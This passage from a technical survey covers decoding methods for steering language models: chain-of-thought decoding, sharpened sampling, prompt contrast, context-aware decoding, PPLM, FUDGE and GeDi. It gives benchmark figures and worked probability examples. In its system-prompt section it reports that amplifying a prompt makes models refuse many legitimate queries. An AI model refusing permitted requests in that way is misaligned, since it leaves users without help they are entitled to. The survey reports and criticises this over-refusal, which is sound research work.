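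In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) tried a variant on such tasks with a tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B. The variant branched at the first token but then sampled instead of decoding greedily. On SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages, exact matches with the reference answer fell from 27.6% to 24.3%. One-sentence summaries of news articles overlapped less with the professional versions, and Foodeei and colleagues suggest that confidence is a less reliable guide to quality there. In programming, the rate of solving a problem within two attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But more than half of the reduction in errors came from fewer indentation mistakes, which fell from 165 to 6, so much of that gain may be tidier formatting.

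Luo and colleagues designed GCoT-decoding ("general chain-of-thought decoding") for questions with open-ended answers. It generates one text from each of the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it. With ten texts, it reaches the 89th-ranked token and avoids many near-copies of the same mistake.

The method can also go back and change a token. From the third token on, it looks for the first place where the chosen token's probability falls below 0.2. It then returns to the token just before that one, tries two candidates there, and continues each greedily. When asked what position the American football player Von Miller plays, a model began "Von Miller plays", with a probability of only 0.088 for "plays", and wrongly answered "defensive end". Changing the token before "plays" produced the correct answer, "Von plays the outside linebacker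 position". On SQuAD with Gemma-7B, the method used this step on 28% of questions and corrected the greedy answer in 36.5% of those, or about a tenth of all questions. But the final score rose by only 1.9 points, probably because voting among the other texts had already corrected many of these errors.

GCoT-decoding then appends "So the answer is:" to each text and computes a new score:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\log(1+r_i)}{\max_j \log(1+r_j)} \times g_i$$

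Here $r_i$ is the number of tokens before the appended phrase, and $g_i$ is the average gap between the top two tokens in the answer that follows it. Suppose the longest text has 63 tokens, another has 3, and both have a gap of 0.9. The long text scores 0.9 and the short one scores 0.3. The formula favours longer texts by design, so good results from GCoT-decoding don't show that confidence alone can find the reasoning.

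Finally, the program groups answers by meaning. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar enough lists go into one group. The program then chooses the group with the highest total score. This way, the scores for "They all served as presidents" and "each of them occupied the White House" can be added together, whereas a comparison of exact words would count them as different answers.

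The results are mixed on tests with fixed answers:

| Test | Model | Chain-of-thought decoding | GCoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-7B | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.3% | 41.7% |
| MultiArith | Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 31.3% |
| MultiArith | Gemma-7B | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| MultiArith | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3% | 74.3% |

On SQuAD, GCoT-decoding raised Gemma-7B's score from 42.8% with greedy decoding to 54.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 60.6% to 67.2%. That test accepts any response that contains the reference answer, which favours longer responses. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 44.4% to 38.9%.

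The losses on Mistral and Gemma are consistent with the original method's reliance on taking the last number as the answer. GCoT-decoding drops that rule to work on more kinds of questions.

### Whether the format is a prompt

The "Q:" and "A:" layout is arguably a prompt, as is the "So the answer is" that the program adds for PaLM-2. The layout indicates that an answer should follow, and it probably resembles exam and homework pages in the training data, some of which include worked solutions.

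Wang and Zhou reply that the layout is the most basic one in use, and that an untuned model wouldn't answer without it. Their experiments support them better than this reply does. Greedy decoding used the same layout and still produced few chains of thought, so the layout can't explain the difference between the two methods. Accuracy also rose at every level on the arithmetic puzzles, which had no "Q:" or "A:", only an expression such as "3+5-6=".

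Using the phrase "So the answer is" is easier to defend because the program adds it after the model has finished the text, so it can't have caused any reasoning there. The phrase does affect which text the program chooses. So does the list of permitted answers that the researchers supplied for the coin and lying puzzles, where the program compared the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false".

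A harder objection is that once the program has forced the answer to begin with "You", the model continues from that word just as it would from a prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues' results with "Okay" show how much such a word can change. But one word is too short to contain a method for solving a problem about glasses, so it can only make the model more likely to use a method it has already learned.

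Worked examples in a prompt can also teach the model how to reason. Wang and Zhou found that the standard examples for the lying puzzle teach the model to record who is telling the truth after each statement, and that the model mostly copies this pattern. The third premise is therefore safer stated as "no prompt taught the reasoning" than as "there was no prompt".

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

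Separate evidence comes from a method that forces no opening and scores no final answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew texts from an untuned model after exaggerating its preferences among whole texts:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives the complete text $x$, and α is again a steering strength. When α is 2, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Karan and Du mostly set α to 4.

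Lowering the temperature also makes likely options more likely, but it adjusts each token separately, without accounting for what comes later. Suppose "The soup was" continues with "hot" 55% of the time and "cold" 45% of the time. After "hot", the model writes "and" or "but" with equal probability, so each of those texts has a probability of 27.5%. After "cold", it always writes "again", so that text has a probability of 45%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two first words and, after rescaling, raises "hot" to 60%. Sharpening with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the three complete texts instead, which puts "cold" ahead with 57% because it leads to the single most likely text. In a mathematics problem, sharpening therefore favours a step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that leads to many unlikely ones.

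Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result by rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The program then accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with the probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

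where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance that this rewriting procedure would turn $x$ into $x'$. The correction matters because the procedure itself produces some texts more readily than others. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. For answers of average length, the whole process generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning in the last row used mathematics problems only.

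| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpened sampling, which requires no training, came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. But low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points it gained on MATH-500.

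Choosing by probability helped in Karan and Du's work but hurt in Wang and Zhou's ranking test, probably because the texts in that test varied more in length. Wang and Zhou's ten texts ranged from a bare number to a full paragraph. Karan and Du's sharpened answers averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the model's ordinary answers, so the choice was mostly between chains of thought.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by concentrating the sampler's rewriting on the few positions where the model is uncertain, rather than those where the next token is nearly fixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's original sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, it gave no consistent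 gain, and with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base it did worse than greedy decoding. Part of the problem was the sampler itself, which raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether the ability was there before training. On 120 AIME problems, the untuned model solved 10% with one attempt and the trained model 20%. With 256 attempts per problem, both solved about 61%. So training made correct answers more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems solved with 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses.

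In their next experiment, they had the untuned model generate text but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever the two models disagreed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing only the first word, "Alright", recovered 35% of the gain. When they kept that opening but used the untuned model's most likely token at later disagreements, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the trained model's tokens there.

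These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent is about 250 borrowed tokens per solution. On competition problems, then, a good opening brings out part of the ability, and most of the remaining gain comes from later choices that the untuned model doesn't reliably make.

### Confidence as a training reward

If answer confidence identifies good reasoning, a model should be able to learn from it without seeing any correct answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* tests this idea. The researchers ranked ten texts per practice question by confidence, trained a second model to predict which texts rank higher, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

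A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained on a reasoning model's output improved from 53.7% to 58.6% on GSM8K with one greedy answer per question. Chain-of-thought decoding reached 58.5% with ten texts. Gemma-2-2B rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, a little below the 89.2% from decoding. The Qwen model's accuracy on MultiArith fell by about a point. The reward models trained on the two models' confidence agreed with human raters on 76% and 81% of pairs of mathematics answers. Guessing would get 50%, and the best reward models trained on human ratings got 97%. Confidence therefore contains some information about quality, but much less than human judgement does.

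Confidence can also be much too high. The Qwen model's calibration error on GSM8K, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 43 points before this training and 42 after it. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, it was about 97% confident on average while getting 54% of the answers right.

Training on confidence can't supply missing knowledge, and it may strengthen a confident mistake. On a multiple-choice question about what a person gains by thinking hard about a new subject, the model still chose "fatigue" after the training, but the probability of that answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712. The probability of the correct answer, "knowledge", rose from 0.004 to 0.138.

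### What kind of control this is

Chain-of-thought decoding controls whether the model reasons before it answers, but not what the reasoning contains. Its settings are the number of openings and the rule for choosing among the texts, and neither lets the user specify a polite tone, a particular method or an assumption.

A test of whether sentences about sport are plausible shows how chain-of-thought decoding differs from prompting. One sentence in the test is "Walker Buehler earned a trip to the penalty box." Buehler is a baseball player, and the penalty box belongs to ice hockey, so the expected answer is no. The worked examples usually included in the prompt lead the model to name the person's sport first and then check whether the action fits it. Without those examples, PaLM-2 Large produced both "Sure, if he's playing hockey" and "In the context of a baseball game, no" under chain-of-thought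 decoding. Both answers are sensible, but only the second matches the expected one. Accuracy on the whole test was 58.0%, against 58.8% for greedy decoding. A user who wants the model to assume that Buehler is playing baseball has to say so in the prompt.

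## Strengthening a prompt by contrasting it with another

A prompt can state what the user wants and still have too little effect. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model to play a six-year-old and then asks for the melting point of iron. The model answers 1,538 degrees Celsius because its training as a helpful assistant outweighs the instruction. Prompt contrast strengthens the instruction's effect without rewording it. At each step, the same frozen model runs under two prompts, and a program amplifies the difference between the two sets of logits.

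### The rule

The target prompt describes the wanted behaviour. The default prompt is something neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Both runs see the same question and the same answer so far. The new logits are

$$z = z_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding under the target prompt.

The rule has a simple form in probabilities. Collecting terms gives $(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{target}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{default}}$, and softmax takes the exponential of this. The exponential of a logit is the token's probability times a constant that is the same for every token, and the constants cancel when the results are rescaled to add up to one. The new probability of token $x$ is therefore

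$$p(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)^{1+\alpha} \,/\, p_{\text{default}}(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y} p_{\text{target}}(y)^{1+\alpha} \,/\, p_{\text{default}}(y)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose the model playing the child can start its answer only with "Um" or "Iron". Under the target prompt, "Um" has a probability of 0.4 and "Iron" 0.6. Under the default prompt, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.

| α | Score of "Um" | Score of "Iron" | New probability of "Um" |
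|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4³ / 0.1² = 6.4 | 0.6³ / 0.9² = 0.27 | 0.96 |

Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds of "Um" by six, because those odds are six times as high under the target prompt as under the default. The rule can only amplify a difference that the prompt already makes, so if the two prompts gave the same probabilities, it would change nothing at any strength.

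### When an absurd token wins

The rule favors tokens with a high ratio of target to default probability, even if they are very unlikely under both prompts. For example, a third possible opening could be a stray piece of computer code, with a probability of 0.001 under the target prompt and 0.00001 under the default, and its small share taken from "Iron". At α = 1, the code scores 0.1 and ends up with a probability of about 5%. At α = 2, it scores 0.001³ / 0.00001² = 10, which is higher than the other two scores and gives it a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding would start the answer with the code.

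*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in which contrasting a large model with a small one favored a token that made no sense in the sentence. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was roughly 40,000 times lower, so the token had a higher contrast than the sensible words. The paper's remedy is a plausibility cutoff, which bans every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. When contrasting prompts, the cutoff uses the target prompt's probabilities instead. The top token in the prompt-contrast example has a probability of about 0.6, so the cutoff is 0.06, which removes the code and keeps "Um".

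The cutoff also keeps the contrast from rejecting obvious choices. After the word-piece "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its contrast score was therefore close to zero, and a bad continuation could have scored higher. The cutoff prevents this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate.

### Earlier contrasts

The idea predates its use on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, contrasted an ordinary prompt with one that encourages the unwanted behaviour. To make a model less threatening, they ran it a second time with a preface stating that the text contains a threat. Words that became more probable with the preface were presumably the threatening ones, so the method lowered their probability. This works only if the model can recognise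 a threat. When they tested that ability separately, the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance on any of six unwanted properties, while the largest averaged 72.7% accuracy.

Li and colleagues kept the prompt the same and subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from those of a large one in the same family. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often, so the difference favours what the large model does better. Pure subtraction ranks tokens as the rule above would at a very large α, which is why the cutoff matters so much there. (DExperts, a related method, contrasts two specially trained models.)

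*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) took classifier-free guidance from image generators and applied it to text by contrasting a model with and without its prompt. For chatbots, it contrasted an edited system prompt with the default one. The paper's strength γ equals 1 + α. In a blind test with the chatbot GPT4All at γ = 3, people judged that the contrasted answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. The answer's relevance to the user's question did not suffer until γ reached 4. The 611 votes were spread over six strengths, so each figure rests on roughly a hundred votes.

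The programming tests show a loss of variety. With a small code model, CodeGen-350M, a mild γ of 1.1 raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%. But the share solved within 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, because the model never solved some problems that it had occasionally solved before. At γ = 2, both figures were well below those of ordinary sampling.

Context-aware decoding contrasts a question with a document against the question alone. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model still answered that there were two. Subtracting the logits for the question alone weakens the influence of such outdated knowledge. On questions whose documents had been altered to contradict what models learned in training, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from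 9.6% to 37.7% at α = 1. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 XXL's answers already matched the altered documents 73.0% of the time, and its accuracy rose only 4.1 points on these questions and fell 3.0 points on the unaltered ones.

Tao and Agrawal (2026) examined such losses more closely in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. They asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage about him, but context-aware decoding returned "Richard Harris", the first actor. Suppose the passage, by mentioning a first actor, had raised Harris's probability from 0.005 to 0.10 and lowered Gambon's from 0.98 to 0.85. At α = 1, Harris would score 0.10² / 0.005 = 2 and Gambon 0.85² / 0.98 = 0.74. The plausibility cutoff would not exclude Harris, since 0.10 is more than a tenth of 0.85.

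Tao and Agrawal's solution is to choose between the two prompts at each token. Their program ignores the passage if it barely changes the probabilities and the model is already confident. Otherwise it uses the logits computed with the passage, and it contrasts the two prompts only if the model is still undecided, which happened for 1–2% of tokens. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 questions of each of four kinds, removing the contrast changed the score by at most one question per kind. For tuned models that answer from documents, deciding when to use the document seems to matter far more than amplifying its effect.

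### System prompt strength

Dong and colleagues apply the contrast to system prompts and present α as a way to adjust how strictly the model follows them. They tested five tuned open-weight models at temperature 0, and their formula has no plausibility cutoff. The first two of their five benchmarks test how well models follow restrictions. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. OffTopicEval gives the model a narrow job, such as medical assistant, and measures how many legitimate queries it accepts and how many off-topic ones it refuses. Each cell gives the percentages at α = 0, 1 and 2.

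| Model | IFEval, strict accuracy | Legitimate queries accepted | Off-topic queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 → 65.0 → 60.3 | 53.3 → 36.5 → 25.1 | 65.5 → 76.2 → 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9 → 68.0 → 61.0 | 88.8 → 83.8 → 75.0 | 33.1 → 46.5 → 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.3 → 70.4 → 65.6 | 90.4 → 79.9 → 73.1 | 51.9 → 61.3 → 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 80.3 → 76.7 | 98.9 → 72.5 → 43.9 | 17.9 → 60.6 → 80.7 |
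| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 → 81.5 → 73.9 | 80.3 → 66.0 → 61.0 | 50.3 → 75.5 → 77.2 |

At α = 1, strict accuracy on IFEval rises by an average of 3.1 points in Dong and colleagues' table, though their text states 5.2. Llama gained 8.5 points, and the other four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5. Qwen2.5-7B started with the lowest accuracy but gained 1.2 points, which conflicts with their statement that models with lower initial accuracy benefited most. At α = 2, every model except Llama did worse than with no contrast.

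The gain also depends on how the prompt is worded. With four other wordings of the same instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored up to seven points lower without the contrast and gained between 4.4 and 11.6 points at α = 1. Across all five wordings, the contrast narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 7.0 points to 3.6. It may therefore be most useful when the prompt is weak, and the main table may understate its value because it uses the wording that gained least.

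The OffTopicEval results show a serious side effect. In Dong and colleagues' table, the acceptance of legitimate queries falls for all five models, and by α = 2 Llama refuses more than half of them, although the paper describes acceptance as stable or even rising. The formula amplifies the prompt's unwanted effects along with the wanted ones, which may explain the fall. Suppose that, for a genuine medical question, the probability that the model starts with a refusal is 0.2 under the medical prompt and 0.01 under the default. At α = 1, a refusal scores 0.2² / 0.01 = 4 and an answer scores 0.8² / 0.99 = 0.65, so the probability of a refusal rises from 20% to 86%.

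Choosing a better second prompt avoids most of this damage. Dong and colleagues also tried replacing the default prompt with a negative prompt describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, whatever its role. At α = 3, Llama refused 62.8% of off-topic queries, about as many as with the default contrast at α = 1, but accepted 96.2% of legitimate ones instead of 72.5%. The other four models accepted more legitimate queries than they had without any contrast.

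The negative prompt worked poorly on off-topic queries disguised to look legitimate, although Dong and colleagues single out its handling of these queries as a strength. Llama refused only 4.8% of them at α = 3, compared with 15.4% under the default contrast at α = 1. The other four models refused fewer than they did without a contrast.

The remaining three benchmarks test behaviour that goes against a model's training. In the first, statements describing a persona are meant to shift the model's answers about personality, politics, ethics and risk, and the score runs from 0 to 1. In the second, the model solves mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student. In the third, the model writes as someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, and the score is the difference in school grades between the text's Flesch-Kincaid reading level and the target.

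| Model | Persona score, one statement | Accuracy as strong student, % | Accuracy as weak student, % | Error in school grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.71 → 0.73 | 91.0 → 89.5 → 83.0 | 88.0 → 46.5 → 30.0 | 2.80 → 2.23 → 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.69 → 0.76 → 0.80 | 92.5 → 90.0 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 31.5 → 11.0 | 3.36 → 2.09 → 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 → 0.80 → 0.83 | 95.0 → 96.5 → 83.0 | 94.5 → 44.5 → 21.5 | 2.74 → 2.39 → 2.46 |
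| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 → 0.82 → 0.87 | 83.5 → 75.5 → 65.5 | 43.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 | 1.66 → 1.46 → 1.39 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.83 → 0.88 → 0.91 | 89.0 → 88.0 → 81.5 | 19.0 → 13.0 → 10.5 | 3.13 → 2.70 → 2.55 |

Contrasting the prompts raised the persona scores for every model, but a longer prompt raised them more. With five statements instead of one and no contrast, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.93, and each scored higher than it did with one statement at α = 2. Adding four statements to a prompt also takes much less compute than running the model twice.

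The student test is the strongest evidence for the method. Qwen2.5-14B got 91.0% of the problems right when told to play a weak student, almost the same as when told to play a strong one. At α = 1, the weak student's accuracy fell to 31.5%, while the strong student's fell by only 2.5 points. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the mistakes resemble a real student's, since garbled text would lower it too.

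The rule pushes text away from the default assistant's style, but nothing in it stops the text at the requested reading level. Although the average error fell, Qwen2.5-14B's text under one of the prompts for a six-year-old went only from grade 7.7 to grade 6.3 at α = 2, with a target of grade 2. Under one of the prompts for an 18-year-old, the text overshot the target of grade 12, going from grade 14.4 to 9.9 at α = 1 and 9.1 at α = 2. Someone who wants a particular level has to find the right α by trial, and it may differ for each persona.

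*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu et al., 2025) had earlier tested nearly the same contrast with a plausibility cutoff. It ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without its system prompt on the paper's own version of IFEval. Accuracy rose from 66.6% to 77.2% at the best strength, equivalent to α = 0.9, so the large gain for Llama appears in both studies. The same contrast had almost no effect on a test in which users try to talk the model out of its rules, which is a weakness for developers who want it as a safeguard.

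### Contrasting only uncertain tokens

A reasoning model's chain of thought contains many tokens that are hardly in doubt. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, leave these alone and apply a contrast only where the model is unsure. Their measure of confidence at position $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. This differs from the answer confidence used in chain-of-thought decoding, and it can look backwards at first. When one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. With k = 3, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

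The program compares the model's confidence in each token with its confidence in recent tokens. When confidence is unusually low, the program applies the same formula as before, but takes the second set of logits from a damaged copy of the text instead of a different prompt. In that copy, a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens the model was most confident about. Suppose the chain of thought has established that there are 12 balls, and the model is unsure whether to multiply or divide. The damaged copy may lack the "12", so the model's preference when given that copy depends less on the problem. Subtracting that preference is meant to leave what the reasoning so far supports.

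Tang and colleagues tested three reasoning models on four sets of competition mathematics, with eight runs per problem. Each cell shows percent accuracy with ordinary sampling, then with the contrast. The figure in brackets is for MTI, an earlier method that also intervenes at uncertain tokens.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 77.1 (72.4) | 73.8 → 78.8 (76.7) | 79.6 → 81.7 (81.7) |
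| AIME 2025 | 63.8 → 67.9 (66.8) | 67.9 → 71.7 (69.5) | 68.8 → 73.8 (74.0) |
| BRUMO 2025 | 61.7 → 65.0 (67.1) | 69.6 → 72.5 (70.0) | 72.8 → 75.0 (73.6) |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.9 → 46.3 (40.0) | 44.6 → 47.9 (53.3) | 49.2 → 50.8 (50.2) |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 3.4 points on average. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gain, since Qwen3-4B's rise on AIME 2024 amounts to nine more correct answers out of 240. The AIME 2025 gains are probably somewhat inflated because Tang and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds on that test. Qwen3-8B did not improve there with another of the four settings they tried. They used the chosen settings unchanged on the other three tests, so those gains are more reliable evidence.

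Qwen3-8B's answers also became much shorter on the two AIME sets, with fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and stayed about the same length on the other two sets. These results suggest that better choices later in the chain can still help models trained to reason, even though forcing an opening helped them little.

### Two passes and full access

Every contrast needs a second set of logits, which normally means a second pass through the model for each new token. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) therefore estimates that context-aware decoding takes twice as much computation as regular generation. With a long document, the increase in total computation can be much smaller, because only one of the two runs processes the document. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a formula that counts the document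 once and the question and answer twice. For a document of 2,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 100, the total rises from 2,120 tokens to 2,240, or 6%. For a system prompt of 50 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the total nearly doubles.

Intervening only at uncertain tokens saves less computation than it seems to. Tang and colleagues' program adds every token, or its placeholder, to a second cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the text again. Filling this cache takes computation even at steps where no contrast follows. Processing several waiting tokens at once would be faster.

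The same computation could instead run a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided models twice their size on nine tasks. They found no significant difference on five, while the guided and larger models each did better on two. Guidance needs less memory because both passes use the same weights.

The contrast also needs the full logits, so anyone who can use it is usually running an open-weight model, which they could fine-tune instead. Mu and colleagues did so with about 150,000 examples and 30,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.0% on their version of IFEval with a single pass, compared with 77.2% for the original model with the best contrast. Adding the contrast to the fine-tuned model raised its score by at most 1.1 points, well within the margin of error.

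## Modules that steer the properties of the text

Prompt contrast can only amplify an effect that a prompt already has. A control module can go further because it learns the desired property from examples, such as comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The first modules, from 2019 to 2021, steered GPT-2, an untuned model that follows instructions poorly. Newer ones steer much larger models towards human preferences. Most multiply the model's ordinary probabilities by a second factor, and Bayes' rule shows what that factor should be.

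### Bayes' rule for the next token

Suppose a model is commenting on a student's work and has written "Your essay is". The possible next words are "bad", "promising" and "long", and the finished comment should be polite. For a token $x$, the text so far $s$ and the wanted attribute $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid s, a) = \frac{P(x \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, x)}{P(a \mid s)}$$

The first factor is the token's ordinary probability. The second is the chance that a text continuing from that token will have the attribute. The denominator is the same for every token, so it only rescales the results.

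| Token | Ordinary probability | Chance of a polite comment | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| promising | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.49, which is the chance, before the model chooses the word, that the comment will be polite. If the estimates are exact, steering gives the same result as writing many comments and discarding the impolite ones. That method would discard about half the comments here, and nearly all the texts if only one in ten thousand had the desired property.

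To steer more strongly, a program can raise the second factor to the power α. At α = 2, the probabilities become 0.06, 0.73 and 0.21. They no longer match the word frequencies in the model's own polite comments, because they favour the words that are most reliably polite.

### Pushing on the activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Their method, PPLM, uses either a list of topic words or a classifier with a single layer, which takes the model's activations as input. Before each new token, the program calculates how small changes to the stored activations of earlier tokens would affect the chance of the attribute. It then moves the activations in the direction that raises this chance fastest:

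$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log P(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log P(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

$H$ is the stored activations, $\Delta H$ is the total change so far, and α is the size of each step. ∇ is the gradient, the direction of fastest increase, and γ controls how much the formula evens out gradients of different lengths. After three to ten steps, the model computes new logits from the changed activations.

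Left unchecked, this process soon produces unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier without having the property. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the output probabilities and blend the steered probabilities with the ordinary ones. They also tried writing several texts and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest. Human raters judged the results:

| Method | On the requested topic | With the requested sentiment |
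|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| PPLM, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

For sentiment, choosing among several unsteered texts worked slightly better than steering a single one. The chosen texts were also more fluent, with a rating of 3.65 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for the steered texts. Choosing helped little with topics, because GPT-2 seldom wrote about the requested topic without steering, so often none of the texts were suitable. Steering also satisfied some requests in odd ways. When asked to continue "The chicken" with negative text, PPLM completed the word as "chickenpox" and then wrote about a bad flu season.

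### Judging a text before it ends

The chance in Bayes' rule applies to the finished comment, but the module has to estimate it from the first few words. "Your essay is long" could continue with "overdue for publication" or with "and dull". A classifier trained only on finished texts gives unreliable scores for such fragments. Generating possible endings would give better estimates but require an enormous amount of computation. With three candidate words, ten endings each and 50 tokens per ending, the model would generate 1,500 tokens to choose one word, and real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of candidates.

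*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to predict, from any point in a text, whether the finished text will have a given property, such as politeness. Each training text is cut at every token, and every fragment from the beginning to a cut gets the label of the finished text. If a polite comment begins "Your essay is long", then "Your", "Your essay" and "Your essay is" all become examples of polite text. The same fragments also occur in rude comments, so the classifier learns how often each beginning leads to a polite one. During generation, FUDGE multiplies this estimate by the token's ordinary probability, as in the table above, but only for the 200 most likely tokens, to save computation.

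Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. GPT-2 was given the first line of each couplet and had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first, and ended a sentence. They trained a separate classifier for each requirement and added the logarithms of the classifiers' estimated probabilities to GPT-2's logits, which assumes the requirements are roughly independent.

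FUDGE met all three constraints in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both PPLM and ordinary GPT-2. Shakespeare's verse scored only 45%, because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE ended one line with "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" moves "clear" to the tenth syllable. With a classifier that evaluated only the next word, there would be no reason to prefer "pretty". The constraints lowered quality somewhat, as the average score from an automatic grammar checker fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

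Looking ahead also helped FUDGE keep to a topic. For comparison, Yang and Klein added a fixed bonus to the logits of listed topic words. With this bonus, the model often just repeated the list, and raters scored its fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. Raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and the two had similar fluency.

### Two small models in contrast

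An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a small language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned it on labelled texts, each of which began with a code for its class. During generation, it runs once with the code for the wanted class $a$ and once with the code for the unwanted class $\bar a$. Each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns them into the chance that the text up to token $t$ belongs to the wanted class:

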